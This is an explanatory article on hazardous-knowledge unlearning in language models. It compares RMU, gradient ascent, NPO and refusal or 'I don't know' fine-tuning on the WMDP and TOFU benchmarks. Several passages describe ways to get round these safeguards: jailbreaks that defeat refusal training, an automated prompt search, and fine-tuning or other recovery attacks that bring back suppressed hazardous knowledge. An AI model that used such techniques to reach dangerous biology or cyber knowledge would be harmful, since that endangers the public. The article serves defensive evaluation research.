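# Refusal and "I don't know" fine-tuning as baselines for hazardous-knowledge unlearning

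## What is hazardous-knowledge unlearning, and why compare it with refusal?

Hazardous-knowledge unlearning aims to make a trained language model forget dangerous subject matter, such as research on enhancing pandemic pathogens, while leaving its other abilities intact. The idea comes from privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers asked whether a company could also remove one person's data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Safety researchers later adopted these techniques. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write that the goal for safety is that the changed system should no longer "exhibit or retain" the knowledge in a set of example documents, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change.

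Exhibiting knowledge is different from retaining it, and developers can stop a model from exhibiting knowledge by training it to refuse, a method older than unlearning. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared altered versions of one open model, Zephyr-7B, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology where random guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 64.4%, two unlearned versions scored 29.9% and 29.5%, and a version trained to refuse scored 27.9%. The three altered versions scored about the same, although refusal training isn't designed to erase knowledge. Either it erased the knowledge by accident, or a model can score near chance while retaining it. In the second case, the low scores of the unlearned versions don't prove erasure either.

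### What training changes in a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how the model turns text into these probabilities. Zephyr-7B has about seven billion of them, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular text, so they change with the prompt. The knowledge a model keeps between conversations is therefore stored in its weights, and the activations contain the part of it used for the current text.

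Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the Internet. Fine-tuning continues training on far less text to change the model's behaviour or add some facts. Refusal training and the unlearning methods covered here (RMU, gradient ascent and NPO) are all kinds of fine-tuning. Refusal training and unlearning start from the same weights and adjust them in small steps, but with different objectives.

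Unlearning usually needs a forget set, which is text containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which is text containing the knowledge to keep. Łucki and colleagues give the example of forgetting enhanced pandemic pathogens while retaining general biology. The boundary between the two subjects is only as sharp as the example texts make it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built a biology forget set from research papers and at first used general biology papers as the retain set. They found that their method, RMU, worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, so they switched to text from Wikipedia. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B kept most of its college biology knowledge, but its accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

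### Two benchmarks, WMDP and TOFU

The biology test in the opening comparison comes from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 questions with four options each, so guessing at random would score about 25%. The biology part (1,273 questions) covers subjects such as dual-use virology and the history of biological weapons. The cybersecurity part (1,987 questions) follows the stages of a cyberattack, and the chemistry part has 408 questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

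The questions are a proxy because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself help attackers. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous information, and the team removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private and tested Zephyr-7B on them before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public questions. This is decent evidence that performance on the public questions tracks knowledge of the sensitive material, at least in multiple-choice form.

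Most of the useful measurements also come from biology. In Li and colleagues' tests, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on the biology questions before unlearning, but only 44.0% on the cybersecurity questions. The cybersecurity score is less than 20 points above chance, so unlearning has little room to lower it, and noise obscures the differences between methods. They did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

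*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), grew out of the privacy problem. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, covering details such as birthplace, parents' professions, genre and prizes. Because the authors are fictitious, no model's pretraining data can have included them. The researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs. This raised the overlap between the answers of Meta's Llama-2-7B and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then try to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while it keeps what it learned about the others.

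TOFU is valuable because it provides a comparison model. Its facts about invented authors are taught in a single, known fine-tuning run, so anyone can repeat the run without the authors that are to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues call the result a retain model. Its answers about those authors show how a model responds when it has never learned about them, and ideally an unlearned model would be statistically indistinguishable from it. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as "the de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning, and the retain model is probably a large part of the reason.

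WMDP does not come with a comparison model that was never taught the hazardous material. Its subject matter overlaps heavily with ordinary pretraining data, as *ICCU* (2026) points out, so researchers can apply unlearning directly to an off-the-shelf model without teaching it anything first. But creating a never-taught model would require a second pretraining run on filtered text. The literature calls such retraining the "gold standard", a term that *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) deliberately puts in quotation marks. Retraining is often prohibitively expensive. It also guarantees less than it seems to, because developers can delete a document from the training data but not a general idea that the model pieces together from many other documents.

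WMDP therefore tests unlearning of knowledge that a model absorbed in pretraining, from sources nobody can fully list, while TOFU tests unlearning of facts added by a short fine-tuning run. Success with fine-tuned facts may not carry over to pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) warn in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that tests on fine-tuned facts can overstate how robust an unlearning method is. WMDP results therefore matter more to someone worried about biological weapons. TOFU is useful for a narrower question, because it is the only one of the two with a reference for what genuine ignorance looks like in a model's output.

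### Removal and suppression

Removal means that the information is no longer in the model's weights, while suppression means that it is still there but the model does not normally output it. Bogen and colleagues draw a similar distinction and attribute much confusion in policy debates to treating these separate goals as one. Part of the problem is that people think of a model as a database, where someone can find a record and erase it. A model's weights cannot be read that way, and no identifiable group of them holds a given document.

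*SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts unlearning methods by what their designers intend. It classifies gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set, and its gentler variant NPO as removal. It classifies training a model to say "I don't know" as suppression, along with RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on dangerous text. Li and colleagues, who invented RMU, instead present it as a way of removing hazardous knowledge, although they concede in passing that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

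This disagreement is a good reason not to define unlearning by what a method is intended to do. Ren and colleagues themselves review findings that many methods designed to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it. Safety depends on whether the information is still in the model after training, so the definition should not refer to the method.

Deeb and Roger provide a criterion for whether unlearning has removed a fact. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948, but we can imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949 and every document agrees. Developers in both worlds train a model in the usual way, then apply the same unlearning process to this fact. If the process really removes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which world a model came from. Any two training runs give somewhat different weights because training involves chance, but the differences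 would have nothing to do with the year.

In symbols, let Y be the answer to the question, θ the weights after ordinary training and U the unlearning process, so that U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning. The process fully removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the average amount one learns about one quantity by observing another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand and one can determine the right year from the weights, the weights carry one bit of information about Y, the maximum for a question with two possible answers. Full removal reduces this to zero.

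A model trained to answer "I don't know" gives the same reply in both worlds. But its weights may still encode the year, so it can pass every test of its ordinary replies and still fail the criterion. Excessive unlearning also fails. If training makes a model always pick the wrong year, anyone who knows this can choose the other option, so a score of 0% on two-option questions reveals as much as a score of 100%. A model that doesn't know the answer should score at chance, which is 50% in this example and 25% on WMDP.

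Deeb and Roger describe several limits of this criterion. It applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. For example, a model that has unlearned the World Health Organization's founding date would and should still know from general background that it was not founded a million years ago. Their test for removal also excludes skills such as programming, which do not break up into independent facts. Finally, the quantity cannot be measured directly, since nobody can train models in worlds with different histories.

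Researchers use recovery tests to check indirectly whether a model still contains the hazardous knowledge. A recovery test changes the model's input, activations or weights without reteaching the knowledge, then measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. Any accuracy that returns must have come from information still in the model. If none returns, the information may be gone, or the test may have been too weak to find it.

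### What a refusal baseline is for

The safety case for unlearning starts from a weakness of refusal. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers relied mainly on training models to refuse harmful requests, and that attackers could get around this training with inputs called jailbreaks. Unlearning aims to remove the hazardous knowledge itself, so that even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing, the attacker would have no such knowledge to extract.

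Barez and colleagues argue that even after unlearning removes hazardous knowledge, a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless knowledge that it rightly kept. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removal is not strictly necessary, since information that is hard enough to reach could be safe enough. They still prefer removal as a target because no one can try every jailbreak, and developers who test only a few tend to overestimate their defences.

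The argument for unlearning is that it protects better than refusal training does, so an experiment can support it only by including refusal training as a baseline, the alternative with which it compares a new method. The untouched model is the easiest baseline to use, and RMU looks impressive next to it. In Li and colleagues' measurements, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. But the score of Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained model fell just as far, so a drop of this size is not evidence that a method removed the knowledge.

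Li and colleagues did not include a refusal-trained model in their experiments. They compared RMU with three other unlearning methods, which left Zephyr-7B at 59.5%, 50.2% and 43.8% in biology and did more harm to its general abilities. RMU was clearly the best of the four, but the comparison did not show whether it improved on refusal, the safeguard whose weakness had motivated the project. They remarked that an unlearned model might "still retain hazardous knowledge, but refuse to answer", and they looked inside their models for leftover knowledge, but they had no refusal-trained model for comparison. Maini and colleagues had asked much the same question about privacy, namely how anyone can tell whether information about a person is gone from a model that always declines to talk about that person.

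An unlearned model can be compared with a refusal baseline, which is the same starting model fine-tuned to decline questions on the forget topic. Łucki and colleagues made theirs with DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, in this case a refusal over the correct answer. To keep the comparison fair, they trained it to refuse on the topics the unlearning methods targeted, not on harmful requests in general.

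They also consider unlearning a failure if even one method can recover significant accuracy without teaching the model the knowledge again. Comparing with a refusal baseline helps show how serious such a failure is. If the same recovery test restores an unlearned model and a refusal-trained one to about the same score, the unlearning method has provided no more protection against that test than refusal training would have.

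## How do RMU, gradient ascent and NPO change a model?

Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in their loss, a number computed from the model's outputs or activations that training tries to make as small as possible. At each step the software calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compare twelve unlearning methods and write their common form as

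L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights. The forget loss goes down as the model moves away from its old behaviour on the forget set. The retain loss goes up as the model gets worse on the retain set, and the number λ sets how much that counts. If λ is too small, the model loses unrelated abilities, and if it is too large, the model may hardly forget anything. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU differ mostly in the forget loss.

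### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y after the question x. (On running text, such as the research papers in WMDP's forget set, the next token takes the place of the answer.) This loss is zero when the model is certain of the right answer, and it grows as the probability falls. Gradient ascent reverses the sign, so its forget loss, averaged over the forget set, is

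L_forget = log p(y|x)

According to *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the reasoning behind gradient ascent is that the model learned the forget set by lowering its prediction loss on it, so raising that loss should roughly undo the learning.

But log p has no lowest value. It is −4.6 when the model gives the answer a one-in-a-hundred chance and −13.8 at one in a million, and further training can always lower it. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a simple classifier, the size of the gradient on the correct answer is proportional to 1 − p. In ordinary training this factor shrinks as the model learns, so the weights settle, but in gradient ascent it grows toward its maximum as the model forgets, so the weights keep changing quickly even when the answer is practically gone. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that a network's weights and gradients can grow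 without limit under this kind of training.

The resulting output is usually gibberish. Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability taken from the correct answer goes to other tokens, and the training objective does not specify which. A model calculates its probabilities from raw scores called logits. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that training can make an answer less probable by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other tokens, which need not form a sentence.

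*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TOFU, a question about which book by an invented author best shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. A model retrained without this author made up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", while a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". Under the original model, the log-probability was −0.007 for that model's own, correct answer, −1.00 for the made-up title and −1.50 for the string of "keen". If the only aim is to make responses improbable, gibberish counts as better forgetting than the reply of a model that never learned about the author.

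The lowest possible probability is also the wrong target for another reason. Lu and colleagues found that the probabilities the retrained model assigned to the true answers varied widely. Some facts are easier than others to guess from the model's legitimate knowledge. Driving all the probabilities toward zero therefore makes the true answers less probable than they would be for a model that had never learned them.

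Gradient difference adds a retain loss, the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set:

L = log p(y|x) on the forget set − log p(y|x) on the retain set

Maini and colleagues drew one retain example at random for each forget example, which worked better than gradient ascent alone. But models still produced gibberish after only two passes through the forget set, even when the method had access to retain data. When they used gradient difference to remove knowledge of ten invented authors, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, answers about real authors less so, and answers about general world facts hardly at all.

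Even with the added term, the total loss has no lower bound, because the forget part can keep falling without limit. The term can only hold the model in a balance between two opposing forces, and *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) places that balance at the edge of a cliff. Plain gradient ascent has no such balance. In that paper's experiments, its loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps and its score for general usefulness fell to 0.000. The paper excludes gradient ascent from its comparison of 14 methods, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method".

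### NPO and SimNPO

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to keep the direction of gradient ascent but slow it down. They started from DPO and dropped the preferred response, keeping only the rejected one. Write p₀(y|x) for the probability that the model gave the answer before unlearning began. The forget loss is then

L_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)

averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As p approaches zero, the fraction vanishes and the loss approaches log 1, which is zero. This loss therefore has a floor.

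The gradient shows more clearly what changes in training. For each example, it equals the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

If d is how far the answer's log-probability has fallen since training began, this simplifies to W = 2 / (1 + e^(βd)). Suppose β is 0.1. At the start d is 0 and the weight is 1, so the first step is exactly a gradient ascent step. Once the log-probability has fallen by 10, the weight is about 0.54. After a fall of 50 it is about 0.013, which makes NPO's update for this answer roughly 75 times weaker than gradient ascent's. For an answer of 50 tokens, a fall of 50 means that each token has become, on average, about 2.7 times less likely, which is a substantial change but far less extreme than those gradient ascent reaches. The weight depends heavily on β. With β at 0.01, it would still be about 0.76 after a fall of 50, and as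 β approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent.

The weights still drift under NPO, but apparently more slowly than under gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple logistic model that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Their proof doesn't cover large language models, but their experiments with Llama-2-7B on TOFU suggest the same pattern.

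TOFU rates an unlearned model on two scales. Model utility, from 0 to 1, combines its performance on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model's behaviour on the forget set with that of the retain model. A high value means the test finds no significant difference between the two, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped drastically. A developer would have to stop at the right moment, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when that moment comes. When the task was to forget 20 authors, only NPO with a retain loss passed 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility.

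The retain loss also improved forget quality, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that it preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO disrupts the specific fact, so the unlearned model gives fluent answers with the wrong names, as the retain model does.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, noticed that NPO's weight stays near 1 for most examples early in training, when the model still resembles its starting version, so NPO initially does much of the same damage as gradient ascent. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the starting model and adjusts for the answer's length in tokens, |y|, which gives the forget loss (2/β) · log(1 + p(y|x)^(β/|y|)). They compared the methods on forgetting ten TOFU authors:

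| Llama-2-7B on TOFU | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | below 0.001 |
| Gradient difference | 0.56 | below 0.001 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| SimNPO | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Retain model | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Gradient difference and NPO score almost the same on utility, but only NPO and SimNPO come close to the forget quality of a model that never learned the facts.

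These are good results for facts about invented authors, but giving the loss a lower bound doesn't change which outputs make it small. Lu and colleagues object that NPO, like gradient ascent, still favours improbable text, including gibberish. This happened on WMDP when Fan, Wang and colleagues applied NPO to Llama-3-8B and gave it a question about the risks of synthesising virus genomes. Given four options, the model picked a wrong one, which counts as successful forgetting, but when asked to write its answer, it repeated the string "@nate". Its logits for all four options had dropped to similarly low values, far below those of the junk tokens it produced. The damage also extended beyond the topic, since the model answered 46% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, against 60% for a version trained with RMU.

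### RMU

RMU's loss does not contain the probability of any answer. It works on activations at one chosen layer, where the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. Before training starts, the developer draws a random direction u, which then stays fixed, and chooses a length c. With h(t) for the activation vector at token t, the forget loss is

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

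which is the squared distance between the model's activations and the random target. The retain loss uses a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations are h₀(t):

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

In each round of training, the software runs a forget text through the model and measures how far the model's activations are from the target. It then runs a retain text through both the model and the frozen copy and measures how far apart their activations are. It adjusts the weights to shrink the weighted sum of the two distances. Li and colleagues found that changing weights in the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. In Zephyr-7B, they chose the seventh of 32 layers, so training left the other 29 layers unchanged.

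RMU steers activations toward a random direction, but its first version used a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the direction made no difference and that the benefit came from making the activations larger. They attribute this to later layers having trouble processing activations of abnormal size. In Yi-34B, a larger model, activations on the forget texts rose sharply after about 200 training steps. Activations on general biology and computing texts stayed close to those of the original model, although the retain set contained neither kind of text.

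Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) give a more formal account in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They assume that training succeeds completely, so that every token of a forget text produces the same vector c·u plus a little noise. The later layers then receive almost no information about what the text says. They show that the next-token logits are then approximately random, with a spread that depends on the noise and on how the later layers transform it. As a result, the model has low confidence in every continuation and writes something wrong or meaningless.

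Unlike gradient ascent's loss, RMU's forget loss has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the activations match the target. Whether training reaches that minimum depends on c, the target's length. Dang and colleagues found that the loss fails to converge when the activations are already longer than c, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and later layers. Their fix, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length based on the size of the activations on the forget text.

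An RMU model's output on a forgotten topic looks a little different from an NPO model's. On the question about virus genomes, the RMU version of Llama-3-8B in Fan, Wang and colleagues' comparison also chose a wrong option. It wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone", which is made of English words but doesn't answer the question. Its logits stayed closer to the original model's than the NPO version's did, and mainly the order of the four options changed. This is a single example, but neither reply resembles a refusal or the plausible wrong answer that someone ignorant of the subject might give.

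### The 2024 results for RMU

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models. The table gives each score before and after unlearning. MT-Bench measures conversational ability, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
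| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

All three models ended within ten points of chance on the hazardous questions and lost at most two points on MMLU overall. Accuracy fell more in neighbouring subjects, as with Zephyr-7B's virology score. Yi-34B's losses there were large enough that a hospital or a security team would notice. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 46% on MMLU's computer security questions and from 57.2% to 22.3% on virology, slightly below chance.

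Li and colleagues then checked whether the knowledge was merely hidden. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct option from the model's activations at each layer. Trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, the probe did only slightly better than chance. They concluded that RMU does more than mask the information. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because RMU's loss trains the model to scramble its activations on this subject, so a probe can fail even if the weights still contain the facts.

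In the second check, they ran an automated search for text that would make Yi-34B answer a hazardous question when added to the prompt. The search got past the original model's refusals in under 50 steps. The RMU version still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. They tried just one biology question and one cybersecurity question, so the test can't show how reliably RMU resists this kind of search. The search also uses the model's gradients to decide which text to try next, and Dang and colleagues argue that RMU interferes with this guidance. If they are right, the search may have failed even if there was text that would have made the model answer.

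RMU failed the third check. Li and colleagues applied an early version of it to Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions recovered. The recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived unlearning, since the model could have learned the material again from the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues claimed only that RMU withstands attempts to extract the knowledge from models that a company keeps on its own servers, where it can apply unlearning last and outsiders cannot alter the weights afterwards. Łucki and colleagues later tested this claim and recovered much of the lost accuracy.

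### What the losses leave out

The losses of gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO depend only on the probabilities that the model gives to particular texts, while RMU's loss depends only on activations at one layer. None of them measures whether the information remains in the weights. Two models that give the same probabilities on the forget and retain sets have the same NPO loss, even if one has lost the knowledge and the other still has it in a form that those texts don't bring out. Training usually stops at whichever of the two takes fewer steps to reach from the starting weights.

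Removal could still happen as a side effect, but some evidence suggests we shouldn't expect it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that gradient ascent systematically fails to make networks forget when they have more parameters than they need to fit their data. The loss on the forget set rises, but the internal representations of the knowledge stay largely intact. With RMU, the corresponding worry is that knowledge may remain in the layers that training didn't change. Each of these methods changes what the model outputs or computes when it reads forget-set text, and any effect on the stored knowledge has to be measured separately.

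## How is a refusal or "I don't know" baseline built?

Refusal training specifies what a model should output on a forgotten topic, unlike gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) calls methods with a prescribed reply "targeted" unlearning and the rest "untargeted". Researchers have used several losses to teach the prescribed reply, and have also had to find questions for the model to decline. Two refusal-training baselines can therefore differ a lot in how they affect the true answer.

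### IDK fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues introduced IDK fine-tuning together with TOFU. The method keeps each question x in the forget set but replaces the true answer y with a reply r, drawn at random from 100 variants of "I don't know". Training then proceeds as usual, and the forget loss, averaged over the forget set, is

L_forget = −log p(r|x)

This is the ordinary prediction loss with a new answer, r. Zhang and colleagues treat it as one case of a more general loss in which r can be any uninformed reply, such as a plausible but false claim.

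The true answer does not appear in this loss. Its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible replies must sum to one. When the refusals together reach 99%, the true answer can have at most 1%, a log-probability of −4.6, and lowering it further barely reduces the loss. Under NPO, the true answer's log-probability can fall by 50 before the gradient fades.

Yuan and colleagues observed on TOFU that IDK fine-tuning has little effect on the probability of the original answers. They average the probability of each answer token given the question and the correct earlier tokens. A refusal mainly has to change the start of the reply. If the first token of a 50-token answer drops to zero probability, the average falls by at most 0.02. A model can therefore reply "I don't know" every time and still give high probability to the rest of the true answer.

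This also helps explain the main side effect of IDK fine-tuning: models start refusing questions they should answer. TOFU's forget and retain questions are very similar, so a refusal learned on some of them spreads easily to the others. Yuan and colleagues added the ordinary retain loss, but correct answers still disappeared from the retain set almost as fast as from the forget set. The retain loss protects the answer's probability, but a refusal can become the more probable response without reducing that probability much. Suppose the model gives 40% to the answer's usual first token and 60% to "I". If the most probable token is always chosen, the model will refuse every time, although the log-probability of the whole answer has fallen by only about 0.9.

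Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with IDK or DPO replied "I don't know" even to commonsense questions. They think this may be tolerable if the only aim is to prevent unwanted output, but not if the model should behave like one that was never trained on the forget set.

### DPO, and how NPO follows from it

DPO uses the true answer as well as the refusal. Each training example contains a question, a preferred reply r (the refusal) and a rejected reply y (the true answer). The loss is

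L_forget = −(1/β) · log σ(β · log(p(r|x)/p₀(r|x)) − β · log(p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)))

where p₀ is again the probability before training and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula is easier to read in terms of changes since training began. Let u be the rise in the refusal's log-probability and d, as before, the fall in the true answer's. Then

L_forget = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(−β(u + d)))

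The loss depends only on the sum u + d, so training can reduce it by making the refusal more likely, the true answer less likely, or both.

NPO leaves out the preferred reply, so u disappears and the loss becomes

(1/β) · log(1 + e^(−βd))

Since e^(−d) equals p(y|x)/p₀(y|x), this is half the NPO loss. The factor of 2 scales the loss so that NPO's first step equals a gradient ascent step, and it doesn't change the direction of training. NPO is therefore DPO refusal training with the refusal term removed.

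NPO is derived from DPO, but it also generalises gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary learning. Łucki and colleagues reject the suspicion that the link to DPO biases NPO toward behaving like safety training, because of this relationship to gradient ascent. The link to DPO is useful for experiments. If everything else is equal, comparing DPO with NPO shows what teaching a refusal adds to making the original answer less likely.

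The two losses also fade in similar ways. The gradient of the DPO loss lowers the answer and raises the refusal with the same weight,

w = 1 / (1 + e^(β(u + d)))

which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the sum grows. With β at 0.1, it drops to about 1.3% of its starting value once u + d reaches 50, just as NPO's weight does once the answer's log-probability alone has fallen by 50. If the refusal's log-probability has risen by 20, the answer's need fall by only 30. For an answer of 50 tokens, each token would then be about 1.8 times less likely on average, compared with 2.7 times under NPO.

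This hypothetical example shows how refusal training can lower the true answer's probability less than NPO does. The formula does not guarantee this split between the refusal and the answer, because the weight would be the same if the refusal's log-probability fell by 10 and the answer's fell by 60. The refusal's contribution is also limited, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero.

In practice, the settings may widen the gap. Łucki and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for DPO in biology but 0.05 for NPO. At 0.05, the answer's log-probability has to fall by 100 before NPO's weight drops to 1.3% of its starting value, compared with 50 at 0.1. They also trained NPO with a learning rate (which scales each step) ten times as high as DPO's, so their two models differ in more than whether a refusal was used in training.

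### IDK+AP

Yuan and colleagues designed IDK+AP to stop refusals from spreading. It keeps the IDK loss on the forget set and adds an answer preservation loss on the retain set:

L_AP = (1/β) · log(1 + (p(r|x)/p(y|x))^β)

Here x is a question the model should still answer, y is its correct answer and r is again a refusal. The loss is small when the answer is much more likely than the refusal. Unlike the ordinary retain loss, it includes the refusal's probability, so it increases directly when the model starts refusing questions it should answer.

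Its gradient raises the answer and lowers the refusal with a weight of

1 / (1 + (p(y|x)/p(r|x))^β)

With β at 0.1, this weight is about 0.02 when the answer's log-probability is 40 higher than the refusal's, 0.27 when it is 10 higher, and 0.5 when the two are equal. The protection is therefore weak while the model behaves normally and becomes stronger as a refusal becomes more likely relative to the answer.

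Yuan and colleagues tested this on knowledge that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had picked up in pretraining. They trained the model to forget 20 real people and checked its answers about others. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.61 and IDK+AP scored 0.53. IDK fine-tuning and DPO, each with an ordinary retain loss, scored 0.00. The score is a harmonic mean, which drops to zero if any component does, so it exaggerates the collapse somewhat. The IDK and IDK+AP models suppressed the forget set about equally well, so the added AP loss did little to weaken forgetting.

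*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern on TOFU. After training to forget ten authors, models using IDK and DPO with ordinary retain losses scored 0 on utility. IDK+AP scored 75.2 out of 100, against 75.9 for the untouched model. With only two authors to forget, models trained with any of these methods kept most of their utility, so a small forget set can hide the drop.

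The retain set still has to be broad enough. Yuan and colleagues made a model forget 20 TOFU authors at a time over nine rounds, shrinking the retain set each time. By the end, the utility of the model trained with IDK+AP had dropped to nearly zero. It still answered well about the remaining invented authors, but not about real authors or general world facts. Adding examples from Alpaca, an unrelated collection of instructions and responses, to the retain set largely fixed this.

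IDK+AP never uses the true answers to the forget-set questions, because the IDK part uses only the questions and the AP part applies only to the retain set. It therefore lowers the probability of the dangerous answer only indirectly, whereas a DPO baseline trains directly against that answer.

### Imitating a novice, and learning from rewards

ELM, short for erasing via language modeling, doesn't need a list of refusals. Fan, Wang and colleagues describe it as training a model to match the outputs of a reference model whose prompt begins with a phrase such as "As a novice in bioweapons". If c is this phrase and p₀ gives the reference model's probabilities, the forget loss penalises the distance between

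p(·|x) and p₀(·|c, x)

where the dot stands for every possible next token. The training target is therefore a full set of probabilities at each token, not one fixed sentence. They class ELM as a refusal method because the novice phrase steers the reference model toward refusal-like replies.

The reference model still has all its knowledge, though, and the phrase only changes how it responds. ELM trains a model to respond without the phrase as a knowledgeable model does when prompted to act like a novice. The trained model could respond this way because it has lost the knowledge or because it has learned to always act like a novice, and matching the reference model's outputs doesn't show which.

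*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the boundary between questions to refuse and questions to answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. Untrained models almost never refuse the questions they should refuse, so they would earn no reward to learn from, and *RULE* therefore begins with a short round of ordinary training on refusals. This first round works on the forget set but also makes the model refuse similar questions that it should answer.

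The reinforcement learning stage corrects this with near misses, which are forget-set questions that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrites to ask about someone else. If the model is meant to forget Stephen King, a near miss might ask about J.K. Rowling. The reward is higher when the model answers forget-set questions with a refusal that mentions Stephen King, and when it answers near misses without refusing and stays close to what the original model would have said.

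The tests of this method covered real people, news articles and books, but not hazardous knowledge. Near misses would be harder to produce for dangerous biology, because there is no name to swap. Someone would have to write harmless questions that closely resemble dangerous ones, and decide whether each question counts as harmless or dangerous.

### Turning WMDP's papers into questions

Most of these recipes need questions for the model to refuse. TOFU supplies them, but WMDP's biology forget set consists of research papers, and the benchmark's questions are used for testing. A model trained to refuse the test questions might learn to recognise them without learning to refuse other questions on the subject.

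Zare Zade and colleagues go too far in concluding that IDK and DPO work only with question-and-answer data, and that refusal-style outputs "can not be used" with WMDP. The benchmark's training text does not suit these losses as it stands, but researchers had already solved this problem in 2024 by having another language model write questions from the papers.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also tests on WMDP, raises other objections to refusal targets. It argues that pulling the model's varied representations of forget-set text toward one fixed reply may distort the model's behaviour unnecessarily, and may suppress the knowledge on the surface without removing it. These are reasonable objections to refusal as an unlearning method, but not to its use as a baseline, because a baseline doesn't need to remove knowledge.

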